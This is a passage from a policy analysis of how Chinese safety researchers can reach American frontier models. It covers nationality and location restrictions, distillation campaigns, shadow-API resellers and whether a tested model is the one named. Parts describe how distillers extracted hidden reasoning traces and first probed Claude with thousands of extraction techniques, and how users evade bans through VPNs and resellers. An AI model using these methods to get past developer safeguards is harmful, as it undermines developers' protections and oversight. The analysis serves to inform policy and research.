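A nationality rule that takes effect at short notice naturally leads to a shutdown for everyone. A developer can block a country within minutes because every request comes with an IP address, but a request doesn't show the user's nationality. Anthropic had been checking identities for only about two months, and only for some of its users. Nationality is even harder to check on the API, because the customer is usually an organisation. A university may have 40 people using one account, and the developer doesn't know which of them sent a particular request.

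When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic also proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are attacks that bypass a model's safeguards. Its partners in the proposal included Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

The order lasted 18 days. Because the shutdown applied to everyone, Chinese researchers at first lost no more access than their colleagues did. A lasting order that a developer could enforce person by person would have been much harder on Chinese researchers.

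A Chinese postdoc on a temporary visa might work at an American university in a group that tests how well Fable 5 resists jailbreaks. Under the order, the professor would have to keep the postdoc off the group's account, probably by giving each member a separate key and checking everyone's immigration papers. A Chinese colleague with a green card could keep using the account if the order followed the usual exceptions for deemed exports. The postdoc might still be able to write test questions for others to run. It is less clear whether the postdoc could read the model's replies, which much of the analysis requires.

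AI developers would face the same problem with their own staff. A Chinese citizen on a developer's safety team could lose access to the model the team was testing. The developer could apply for a licence for that person, as companies do for deemed exports, but the work would stop until the licence arrived.

The effect in Britain would depend on whom the order excluded. If it excluded only Chinese citizens, the other members of an Oxford laboratory could keep their access. If it excluded everyone except US citizens and permanent residents, the laboratory would lose access for its British professor and most of its other members. Neither OpenAI's location rule nor Anthropic's ownership rule would shut out a British laboratory because of its members' nationality.

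### The rules applied to hard cases

The table compares OpenAI's and Google's location rules, Anthropic's policy and a hypothetical rule barring Chinese citizens. Anthropic's policy restricts access by both ownership and location, which matters most for an American company's laboratory in Beijing, because its owner is acceptable but its location is not. Visiting the company's American headquarters would probably not restore the staff's access to Claude. Foreign companies in China usually operate through a subsidiary registered there, and Anthropic's policy excludes the employees of such a subsidiary wherever they are. They would have to do the work for the American parent company, and even then their eligibility could be disputed.

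A doctoral student enrolled at Oxford belongs to a British university, even if they have a Chinese scholarship. A student enrolled at Tsinghua who visits Oxford for a year still belongs to a Chinese university and is in much the same position as the professor on sabbatical.

| Case | Location rule (OpenAI, Google) | Anthropic's policy | Nationality rule against Chinese citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
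| Research group at a Hong Kong university | No access in Hong Kong; members can use the models while in a supported country | No access, even for university work done abroad | Chinese members have no access; a British member does |
| American company's laboratory in Beijing | No access in Beijing; staff can use the models while in a supported country | No access in Beijing; probably none abroad for staff of a subsidiary registered in China | American staff have access; Chinese staff don't, even at the American headquarters |
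| Singapore non-profit with Chinese funding | Access | Access unless people or organisations in China control it; unclear if it merely depends on their money | Depends on each employee's citizenship |
| Chinese citizen taking a doctorate at Oxford | Access | Access under the written policy, with some risk of losing the account after a passport check | No access |

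## Whether the reasons for the restrictions apply to safety testing

When Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled organisations in September 2025, it cited the risk of legal compulsion. It also warned that they could use Claude to build tools for the Chinese military or train rival models on Claude's outputs. It wanted AI to advance "democratic interests", and it has long supported export controls that protect America's lead.

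Anthropic was writing about companies, which are very different customers from a university group that wants to measure how often Claude refuses dangerous requests. Some of these reasons apply much more strongly than others to such a group.

### Legal compulsion and military use

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. It makes no exception for universities, so the argument about compulsion applies to a laboratory at Fudan as much as to Alibaba. But Alibaba holds data about its customers, while a team testing Claude receives only the replies to its own questions. If the authorities demanded the team's files, they would get test prompts, scores and any attacks that had worked. Much of that usually appears in a published paper. The sensitive part is whatever the team has held back, such as a new attack or the malicious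 code that Claude wrote in response to it.

There is good evidence that the Chinese military wants capable models. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the American think tank IAPS, cites a review of more than 9,000 Chinese military procurement requests from 2023 and 2024, which found active demand for AI, including DeepSeek's models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user, probably linked to the Chinese military, who loaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to check whether one person was behaving abnormally. The user thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi, but Moonshot had secretly forwarded the request to Claude.

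A safety evaluator doesn't do this kind of work, but an evaluator's API key gives access to the whole model, so it can also be used to ask about drone guidance. Anthropic found researchers at apparently respectable institutions doing sensitive work through disguised accounts. One used a rented American server to plan experiments on a bird flu virus, including mutations linked to airborne spread.

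Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with possible military or other harmful uses. Its automated filters couldn't reliably judge intent in such work, so Anthropic concluded that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only to vetted users. That supports examining each user closely, but it supports banning all evaluators in China only if Anthropic can't trust any Chinese institution to vouch for them.

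### A lead worth protecting

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of about seven months since 2023, according to Just Security, an American law and policy journal. Whether to protect that lead is a political judgement, and someone who doubts that American control of AI makes the world safer will oppose protecting it whatever the evidence.

Even someone who accepts the competition argument for the restrictions has little reason to fear a refusal test. A Chinese developer can't build a more capable model from the finding that Claude refuses 95% of requests about nerve agents. The finding might help it build a safer model, an outcome American developers say they want. A capability test is somewhat more useful to a competitor because it shows where the competitor's own models fall short, but many other groups already publish scores for American models.

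Shanghai AI Laboratory exists partly to support the Chinese AI industry, and its staff develop models as well as test them. An American developer could reasonably worry that the laboratory might also use the outputs for purposes other than safety testing.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". Suppose a company wants its model to get better at repairing software:

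1. The company collects 50,000 programming problems.
2. A program sends each problem to the teacher through the API and saves the reply.
3. The company runs the code in each reply and throws out the solutions that fail.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the remaining replies, one token at a time.

For each reply, the training program calculates how badly the student would have predicted the teacher's text:

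loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

n is the number of tokens in the reply, p₁ is the probability the student gave to the teacher's first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.10 adds 2.30 to the sum, while one at 0.60 adds 0.51. The program adjusts the student's parameters to lower the loss, and over many examples the student learns some of the teacher's way of solving problems.

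The teacher model can also act as a grader. The student model attempts a problem several times, the teacher scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek of using Claude this way.

Helen Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, told American senators that distillation is "not inherently nefarious" (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She said that Google distils its small Gemini Flash models from larger ones, and that most people accept distillation by academics who aren't building a commercial competitor. OpenAI offers its business customers tools for distillation, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank. Anthropic objects to covert, unauthorised campaigns on an industrial scale, which usually depend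 on fake accounts, stolen payment cards or stolen API keys.

The most valuable material for a student model is the teacher's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working through a problem before it answers. OpenAI and Anthropic normally hide the full trace and show a summary. Claude's API also returns a coded reference to the trace so that later requests in the same conversation can build on it. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new conversations and got Claude to turn them back into the original reasoning.

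### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Reuters saw a letter about Alibaba that Anthropic sent in June. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the letter described 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. Anthropic published larger figures in September.

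| Anthropic's disclosure | Accused company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
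| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| September 2026 | Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The two Alibaba figures overlap in time, so they can't be added together.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a different kind of campaign, in which the operators tried to make the company's models reveal their hidden reasoning. According to a Japanese news summary by 春夏冬 (2026), *米当局、中国AI6社が米国製AIを「産業規模で蒸留」と警告 OpenAIとアンソロピックも遮断を公表*, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests on 24 and 25 July, and OpenAI had blocked a wider group of over 15,000 users by 28 July. OpenAI linked the core of the group to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for this, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI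 reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

The American government made its own accusation on 8 September, in a joint cybersecurity advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and thought the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing.

China's commerce ministry responded the next day that the accusations were groundless and that distillation is a neutral technique American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies. The ministry's response defends distillation in general but doesn't address the fake accounts and stolen cards, which are central to Anthropic's complaint.

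*America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), from a research centre at Fudan University, had already made the charge of double standards in more detail. It points out that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained the early open models Alpaca and Vicuna on the outputs of GPT models, and that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose pirated books it had downloaded. It also cites the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, which built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This example is weak because Moonshot had published that model's parameters, so the company had no need to distil it. None of these examples shows that the campaigns against Claude didn't happen.

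Most of the evidence that Chinese labs distilled Western models comes from the companies accusing them. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that other companies saw the same actors. It hasn't published the records, and it used the accusations to argue for stricter export controls. Still, two developers and three government agencies have made similar accusations, and it would be surprising if they were all wrong about the basic practice.

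How much Chinese models gained from distillation is harder to establish. The agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, but they infer this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, which mainly show how much the companies wanted the data. In April, Toner thought distillation was probably not the main reason Chinese developers kept up. Fudan University stresses advances that a developer can't copy from a model's replies, such as DeepSeek's more efficient network designs. However, better American safeguards reportedly helped delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) recommends finding out how much distillation contributes to the threat before adding restrictions.

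### New defences in autumn 2026

OpenAI responded to the July campaign by closing the accounts, tightening its sign-up checks and stopping users from reusing one another's encrypted reasoning. It also began holding back replies that seemed likely to leak reasoning. On 20 November it described further defences in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that the API now drops a model's earlier reasoning if the user edits the messages before it. In OpenAI's own test, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

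OpenAI also closes whole networks of linked accounts, sometimes thousands to tens of thousands in a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). Anthropic has made similar changes to protect Claude's reasoning.

These defences make some safety research harder everywhere. Researchers read reasoning traces to see whether a model is planning to deceive someone or has noticed that it is being tested. O’Shei objects that the trace often shows the first sign that an autonomous program is going wrong, and that paying customers need to see it.

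The American agencies also recommended another defence, which could badly distort an evaluation: developers should "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers without telling the distillers, for instance by making the reasoning shallower. 春夏冬 reports that the agencies also advised developers to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators of such changes. But developers can inform only the evaluators they know about. A team in Shanghai working through a reseller could unknowingly receive the weakened replies and report them as the model's normal behaviour.

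### Comparing a safety test with a distillation campaign

A modest red-teaming study might use 150 harmful prompts, combine each with four attacks and run every combination three times:

150 × 4 × 3 = 1,800 requests per model

DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest in the table, involved 150,000 exchanges, about 83 times as many as the 1,800 requests. The Alibaba campaign in the June letter was 16,000 times as large. At Alibaba's later peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, 1,800 requests would take about a minute.

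If Claude's safeguards work, most of the 1,800 replies are refusals, and a model trained on them would mainly learn to refuse. The campaigns, by contrast, collected solutions to programming problems, long sequences of tool use and the reasoning behind them.

But a developer usually sees individual accounts before it recognises a campaign, and a single account in a campaign looks much more like a researcher's. In the June accusation, Alibaba's accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges each over 45 days. Xiaomi's averaged fewer than 270. Z.AI ran about 770,000 exchanges through a reasoning-extraction program in ten days, or roughly 2,800 for each of its 273 accounts. A researcher who sends 1,800 requests from one account falls near the middle of that range.

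The timing of safety tests can also look suspicious. The agencies told developers to watch for accounts that run day and night and for new subscriptions that immediately reach their usage limit. A doctoral student who opens an account and leaves a test running over a weekend could match both patterns. Toner warned that many measures against distillation would probably also flag legitimate users. Automated safety tests seem especially likely to be flagged.

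### Why a small test can still be a risk

Developers have several good replies to the comparison of volumes. Many small tests can add up to a large dataset, and 84 studies of this size would together exceed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges. Stanford's Alpaca needed only 52,000 generated examples, the equivalent of 29 studies, although a developer today would want much harder material. Anthropic also found that distillation can bring large gains with fewer exchanges than the recent campaigns collected. Still, matching Alibaba's June figure would take 16,000 studies, and a developer would notice that many applications from evaluators.

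Tests of agents are much larger. If each of the 150 prompts is a task that takes an agent 60 steps, the same design needs:

150 × 4 × 3 × 60 = 108,000 requests per model

That is almost three-quarters of the smallest reported campaign. The content is also more useful, because a record of an agent breaking into a test server shows how to do it. According to Anthropic, Z.AI's researchers used public databases of software flaws to write "capture the flag" challenges, then collected another American model's solutions and had Claude grade them. Shanghai AI Laboratory uses the same type of challenge to measure cyber risk, so a developer reading the requests would struggle to tell a safety test from an attempt to copy the skill.

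Anthropic reports that distilling a frontier model can help a student model gain dangerous abilities in biology or cyberattacks even when the transcripts contain little about either, and that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the student. An evaluator could promise to delete the transcripts after scoring them, but the developer would have no way to check, and other researchers need the transcripts to verify the results.

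Red-teaming results can also help attackers directly. Before one distillation campaign, a Chinese laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory then launched a much larger attack using the few techniques that had worked. The first stage was a red-teaming study in size and method. Z.AI also compared the safeguards of different models, gave up on Claude Fable and moved to models whose safeguards it judged weaker. A published safety ranking could help attackers choose targets in the same way.

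Research published from any country carries this danger. A paper by an Oxford group would be just as useful to Z.AI once it appeared online. Researchers commonly reduce the risk by reporting an attack to the developer before publishing it, but a developer can require this only of researchers with whom it has an agreement.

Finally, developers find it hard to verify who is requesting access and why. Anthropic reported in February that distillers often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it tightened its checks on all three. A genuine professor may also advise a company or have students who work for one. A developer could confirm that the professor works at Tsinghua, but it couldn't easily learn where the transcripts went afterwards.

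Together, these replies make a strong case against anonymous access and unlimited tests of agents, but a much weaker one against letting a named university group run 1,800 refusal tests from one registered account. The developer could read every prompt in its logs and stop the account if the requests changed. It would still have to accept some risk that the group would share a successful attack with others.

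### What a broad ban costs

Opponents of broad bans can point out that closed models affect people far beyond the countries whose researchers may test them. Chinese officials and scientists have little reason to accept developers' public claims about their safeguards if no one in China may check them. Toner told the senators that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risks, and she listed safety test results among the things they could disclose without much harm to their business. She was asking for disclosure to the American government, the public and auditors, not for access for Chinese laboratories, but the limited commercial harm from disclosing safety results is relevant to both.

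It is harder to show that excluding Chinese groups has let a particular danger go unnoticed. American and British testers still have access, and some have much more than an ordinary API account provides. But the world loses testers who know Chinese-language use well and don't depend on the goodwill of American companies or the US government.

A ban may also speed up the rivals it is meant to slow. Free Malaysia Today reported in September 2025 that the absence of American products had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own models. Fudan University expects measures against distillation to cause a shortage of good training data at first and more domestic innovation later. After Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan cut off their Hong Kong bankers from Claude, Lo (2026) argued in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* that people who can't use the best American models will settle for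 cheaper Chinese ones that are good enough. These are mostly predictions about the whole market, so access for a few safety laboratories would hardly change how much Alibaba invests in Qwen.

The best-supported argument is that bans push users towards channels nobody can hold to account, and much of the evidence comes from Anthropic itself. Researchers without official access can turn to shadow APIs, which are undocumented resellers that claim to pass requests to a closed model. Anthropic reports that operators of such services often save their customers' exchanges without permission and sell them. SenseTime bought transcripts of this kind for its distillation work. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect the traffic.

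A safety test that goes through one of these services may therefore end up as training data for a Chinese developer, even if the researchers never intended it. With an official account, only Anthropic and the research team would receive the transcripts, and Anthropic would know whom to contact about a dangerous result. If the ban leads researchers to use a reseller for a small refusal test, it may slightly increase the risk of distillation.

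Giving evaluators access wouldn't end the resale of API access, since they are probably a tiny part of the resellers' business. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) doubts that the United States can defeat the system of intermediaries. If Uren is right, the ban shuts out honest evaluators while large companies find ways around it. A developer could answer that even an imperfect ban makes distillation slower and more expensive, which is the purpose OpenAI gives for its own account closures.

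### Exemptions for safety research

No leading American developer appears to have published an exemption for safety researchers in China. Neither Anthropic's commercial terms nor its September 2025 statement mentions one, and OpenAI's and Google's lists of supported places restrict access by location alone. A developer may have made a private arrangement with a Chinese laboratory, but other researchers couldn't apply for it or know its conditions.

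The American government has made some distinctions that could support an exemption. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 condemned industrial-scale distillation by foreign entities but accepted legitimate distillation as an essential part of AI development. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) reports that the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee advanced on 22 April, would require the government to list the organisations responsible for distillation attacks and allow sanctions against them. The government would have little reason to list a university that only tests models for safety.

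In June, Osmonbekov (2026) reported that American export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation at scale. The bans on ordinary API access are largely the developers' own policies, so Anthropic or OpenAI could probably give a university group access without waiting for Congress, unless the group is under separate American sanctions or export restrictions.

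## The routes used instead, and who is closing them

No developer has published an exemption, so a researcher in China who wants to test GPT or Claude has to go through someone else or hide their location. Who holds the account matters because the holder agrees to the developer's terms and loses access if anyone breaks them. The route should also be documented, so that readers of the finished paper can find out which company ran the model. A documented route leads to an official endpoint, an address that belongs to the developer or a publicly known distributor.

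| Route | Account holder | Documented path? | Do OpenAI's terms permit it? | Do Anthropic's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud distributor, such as Microsoft Azure | The researcher's organisation | Yes | Yes, for customers the distributor accepts | Not for Chinese organisations |
| Routing platform that names its suppliers | The platform, which gives the researcher a key | Yes, if the researcher records the supplier | Only in supported places and with OpenAI's approval of the platform | Not for Chinese organisations |
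| Overseas affiliate | The affiliate | Yes | Yes, in supported places | Not if people or organisations in China control it |
| Colleague abroad | The colleague or their university | Yes | Probably, if the colleague runs the tests; no, if they share the key | Unclear for joint work; no, if they share the key |
| Private network tool | The researcher | Yes, but naming it means admitting a breach | No | No |
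| Shadow API | A stranger | No | No | No |

Anthropic permits almost none of these routes. According to 袁, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described an official route in February 2025, telling the policy outlet ChinaTalk that AI services could reach China through an API for beneficial work such as drug research and energy production, with limits on military and other high-risk uses. Safety testing would easily count as beneficial work. Seven months later, Anthropic barred all Chinese-controlled organisations.

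### Cloud distributors and routing platforms

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own data centres and sells access to them through Azure, its cloud business. Customers sign their contracts with Microsoft, so OpenAI's July 2024 block didn't cut off the Chinese customers Microsoft had accepted. A large institution can sign such a contract, but a doctoral student working alone probably can't.

This is the best route in the table for an evaluator who qualifies. The evaluator knows the model's name and version, the developer's terms allow the arrangement, and the evaluator can report exactly where the requests went. Microsoft adds its own content filters, so when a harmful request is blocked, the team has to check whether GPT refused it or the filter stopped it. Measured refusal rates may therefore be higher on Azure than through OpenAI's own API. Microsoft also decides which versions to offer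 and which customers in China to accept, and a laboratory applying in late 2026 would have to ask whether it still accepts any.

Azure also carries Claude, and some Chinese companies used it to get around Anthropic's ban. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* summarises a Financial Times investigation from summer 2026 that found companies reaching Claude through foreign subsidiaries and cloud platforms. The route was documented, but it broke Anthropic's terms, which also apply on other companies' clouds. An evaluator who used it could be confident that they had tested Claude but would risk losing the account.

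Routing platforms offer models from many developers through a single key. The platform forwards each request to a supplier, and the better platforms tell the customer which supplier answered. A team comparing 15 models needs only one program and pays only one bill, but another company sees its prompts. The same open-weight model can also behave differently on two hosts, for example if one host has compressed the parameters to save memory, so researchers should record the supplier for every reply.

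Customers of a routing platform must still follow the developers' regional rules. A platform that enforces those rules blocks the same people OpenAI or Anthropic would, though Chinese researchers can still use it for open-weight models.

### Affiliates, colleagues and private networks

Ant Group gave employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its entity in Singapore, according to the Financial Times investigation. OpenAI and Google knowingly supply some Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese groups, so the same arrangement can be legitimate for their models. A corporate account gives researchers stable access through an official endpoint. But few research groups have a subsidiary abroad, and if Anthropic closes a corporate account, every team that depends on it loses access on the same day.

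University researchers are more likely to have a colleague abroad. A colleague in London can run the tests on GPT and send back the scores, so that nobody in China uses the API. The Beijing team loses some independence this way, because the colleague can read every prompt and has to find time for every repeat run. Sending the API key to Beijing instead would break both OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic's explicitly ban helping others reach Claude from unsupported regions. The colleague would then take the greatest risk, because their whole laboratory may depend on the account.

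Researchers with neither an affiliate nor a willing colleague can open an account through a VPN. Engineers at ByteDance reached Claude this way, and the company reimbursed them for their personal subscriptions. A subscription is less useful to an evaluator than an API key. It covers the chat apps and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and Anthropic adds its own instructions to the user's prompts in both. Tests run through them therefore measure the product as Anthropic has configured it at the time, and another team may be unable to reproduce the results.

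These accounts are also unreliable. 袁 collected stories from Chinese users, including one who lost an account after six months and then couldn't keep a new one for a month. Some people ran several accounts from the same computer and connection, and Anthropic treated the accounts quite differently. In January 2025 a paying customer lost an account that was more than a year old, opened another, and lost that one a minute after subscribing. Anthropic then restored the old account on appeal.

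Losing an account is a minor problem for a chatbot user but a serious one for a long experiment. If an account had an even chance of lasting each month, a three-month study would have a one-in-eight chance of finishing on its original account. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that people who circumvent its rules may lose access or face "other penalties".

The legal position is less clear than the contractual one. The Financial Times reportedly found that the companies' workarounds broke neither American nor Chinese law, but that may not hold for individuals. Chinese rules from the 1990s require international internet connections to go through state-approved channels, and the police can fine violators up to 15,000 yuan, roughly $2,000. A large company can lease an approved line for its staff, but a student with an unapproved VPN could be fined. The authorities seldom seem to pursue people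 just for using one, though.

袁 reports that Claude now has an interface in simplified and traditional Chinese, and that its payment page includes the Chinese card network UnionPay and lists China among the billing regions. Some users concluded that Anthropic finally wanted their money, while others joked that it was luring them in to ban them. The changes don't indicate that Anthropic has relaxed its ban, because many people who read Chinese or hold a UnionPay card live in Singapore, Malaysia or other places where Claude is available.

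### How shadow APIs undercut the developers

In China people usually call shadow APIs transfer stations (中转站). A customer pays the operator, gets a key and sends requests to the operator's address. The operator forwards each request through one of its own accounts and returns the reply. The customer doesn't need a foreign bank card or an account with the American developer, so the developer has no customer account to close. One user who had recovered a banned Claude account in 2024 wrote that they now only dared to use a transfer station.

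The operator usually depends on other businesses. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, which summarises a ChinaTalk report, describes account farms that open accounts in bulk, services that supply phone numbers for sign-up checks, and brokers who make false identity documents. The operator pools many accounts and spreads customers' requests across them, so if the developer closes one, the others take over its traffic. ChinaTalk relied largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, so the outline of this trade is better established than the details.

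Pooled accounts can be remarkably cheap. 苗 (2026), in *OpenAI要求模型路由和AI网关服务接受审查*, a Chinese commentary, puts the prices at some platforms at 5% to 30% of the official rate. The operators save money in several ways:

- They collect the free credit that developers give to new accounts.
- They buy up quota that other customers have paid for but not used.
- They use discounts meant for students or large companies.
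- They split one flat-rate subscription among many customers.
- Some pay for accounts with stolen bank cards.

A made-up example shows how a split subscription can turn a profit. Suppose a subscription costs $200 a month and allows usage that would cost $2,000 through the API. An operator that sells all of this usage at 20% of the API price takes in:

0.20 × $2,000 = $400

An operator that pays $200 for an account and sells all its usage, worth $2,000 at the official price, for $400 doubles its money. But if the developer closes the account after one week, when only a quarter of the usage has been sold, the operator has received just $100. To recover the $200, it would have needed to charge 40% of the official price instead of 20%. Fast closures therefore make shadow APIs more expensive, even if they never eliminate them.

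In this example, the operator can't break even below 10% of the official price, even if nobody closes the account. A seller who charges 5% must be making up the difference some other way, perhaps by using free credits or stolen cards, answering some requests with a cheaper model, or earning money from customers' data. Auditors have found that some shadow APIs give worse answers than the official models, so a very low price is a reason to doubt the results.

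The discount saves a small safety study little money. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 1,800 requests of 1,000 tokens each cost $18 through an official API and $1.80 at a 90% discount. A team would hardly risk its results to save $16.20, so it presumably uses the reseller because it has no official access. But if tests of agents take 108,000 requests averaging 10,000 tokens each, they cost $10,800 at the official price and $1,080 at the discounted one, a saving that could tempt a poorly funded group even in a country where the developer sells access.

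Shadow API operators often keep and sell their customers' exchanges, which is a particular privacy risk for red-teamers. If a team uses a shadow API to find a new way past Claude's safeguards, the operator has the working attack in its logs and can sell it before Anthropic fixes the weakness.

The researcher may also be paying for a crime without knowing it. Besides card theft, *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* mentions the exploitation of people who provide their biometric data, which account sellers need when a developer asks for a selfie. A university ethics committee that reviewed only the harmful prompts would miss this, and it would be hard to investigate because the customer normally doesn't know which account carried a request or who opened it.

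### Closures from July to November 2026

On 26 June 2026, a week before the reports about Ant and ByteDance, WIRED described the trade in Claude accounts. According to 袁, WIRED found accounts for sale on Chinese online marketplaces and in messaging groups, and some sellers claimed that theirs had already passed an identity check. Anthropic told WIRED that it was using identity checks and other methods that it kept changing, and was targeting the proxy networks that resell Claude.

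The Financial Times findings added pressure at the start of July. Anthropic said it was working with its partners to find and ban accounts that broke its policy. It described itself as the only frontier developer that refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, including their subsidiaries abroad. Free Press Journal reports that the effort targeted both the corporate workarounds and the transfer stations.

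Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude Code from 10 July. A developer had found code in the tool meant to detect whether a user was in China or had links to a Chinese AI laboratory. Anthropic said it had added the code in March to combat distillation and would remove it, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic had already excluded Alibaba, so the ban suggests that some employees were still using the tool.

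Chinese authorities were also becoming warier, and around the same time they issued a security warning about a "backdoor" in Claude Code. A state-funded laboratory would now find it harder to justify running the program on its own computers, even to study its risks, though the warning did not make testing Claude illegal. The commerce ministry was also talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

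In August and September, Anthropic expanded its systems for detecting violations and restricting the accounts responsible. In its *Form S-1* (2026), the 26 October registration statement for its share sale, Anthropic estimated that rule-breaking customers had produced 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports. An amended version of 2 November repeated the estimate and gave total revenue of $33.242 billion for the period, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026).

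The filing doesn't identify the customers, so this isn't a figure for China. The true Chinese share of Anthropic's revenue could be well below 5%. It could also be higher than the known violations suggest, because the estimate leaves out customers Anthropic hasn't caught.

Investors also cannot tell from the estimate how much business Anthropic will lose. The company expects the share to shrink but warns that some users will evade its safeguards or return with new accounts. Anthropic also acknowledges in the filing that third parties have circumvented its controls, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), a summary of the filing's passages on China.

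In mid-October Anthropic published an account of its defences against distillation. According to 袁, the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first suspicious activity, and put the false-positive rate of one of its detectors at under 0.1%. If that rate applied to each request in a safety test, a study of 1,800 requests would produce fewer than two false alarms, but an agent test of 108,000 could produce up to 108. The number might be higher for evaluators, because their traffic looks more like distillation than an ordinary customer's does. Even an evaluator authorised to use Claude would therefore benefit from warning Anthropic before a large test.

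On 21 October, OpenAI announced that intermediaries offering direct access to its models, such as routing platforms and gateways, would need its review and approval from 20 November. An app that only uses a model for its own features doesn't need approval under this rule, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). A website that uses GPT to score other models and publishes the results would probably be exempt, but it would probably need approval if visitors could send their own prompts to GPT and read the raw replies.

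Approved services must maintain safeguards consistent with OpenAI's own, investigate violations and coordinate enforcement, according to Eastmoney's *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026). 苗 takes coordination to mean that a user banned from one platform should lose access on the others. This would make it harder for a distiller to switch platforms, but a researcher banned by mistake on one platform could also lose every approved route to GPT at once.

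The rule threatens services that don't know their customers. 苗 describes a platform that has more than 2 million users and accepts anonymous payment. It has handled up to 18.69 billion tokens in a day, about as many as 10,000 refusal studies of 1,800 requests each would use. The platform can hardly investigate violations by people it can't identify, so it will have to change its business or give up GPT.

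苗 thinks OpenAI could easily wipe out the transfer stations but keeps some alive because they reach customers it can't serve directly, take on small and risky accounts, and can watch for distillation. OpenAI's stated reason is simpler. GPT's protection comes partly from its training and partly from the monitoring and human review around it, which an intermediary can weaken. The claim that OpenAI could easily close the whole market is doubtful, since Anthropic has tried much harder to keep Chinese users out and still tells investors that those users may come back with new accounts.

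Approval affects platforms that want a lawful relationship with OpenAI more than it affects resellers that pool accounts under false names. Those resellers were already breaking the rules, and OpenAI still has to find them. A laboratory in Shanghai may therefore lose access to GPT on a routing platform it could have named in a paper, while shadow APIs remain on sale.

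## Whether the model tested is the model named

A laboratory that buys access to GPT through a shadow API must rely on the operator's claim that the replies came from GPT. The laboratory's program requests a model by name, but the operator can send the request to any model and label the reply with the requested name. Readers of the resulting paper need evidence, which researchers call model provenance, that the model named in the paper produced the outputs.

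A safety result is a claim about one particular model, so it is valid only if that model was the one tested. Working code is still useful if it came from the wrong model, but a team that measures how often the wrong model refuses dangerous requests learns nothing about the right one. The team usually can't tell that it has the wrong model, because a refusal from a cheap model reads much like one from an expensive model.

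Researchers who use an official endpoint can't see inside the developer's servers either, so they have to trust the developer, but they know which company it is and have a contract with it. Most of what is known about unofficial endpoints comes from the 2026 audit by Zhang and colleagues, who work mainly at CISPA, a German information security research centre.

### How much published research is affected

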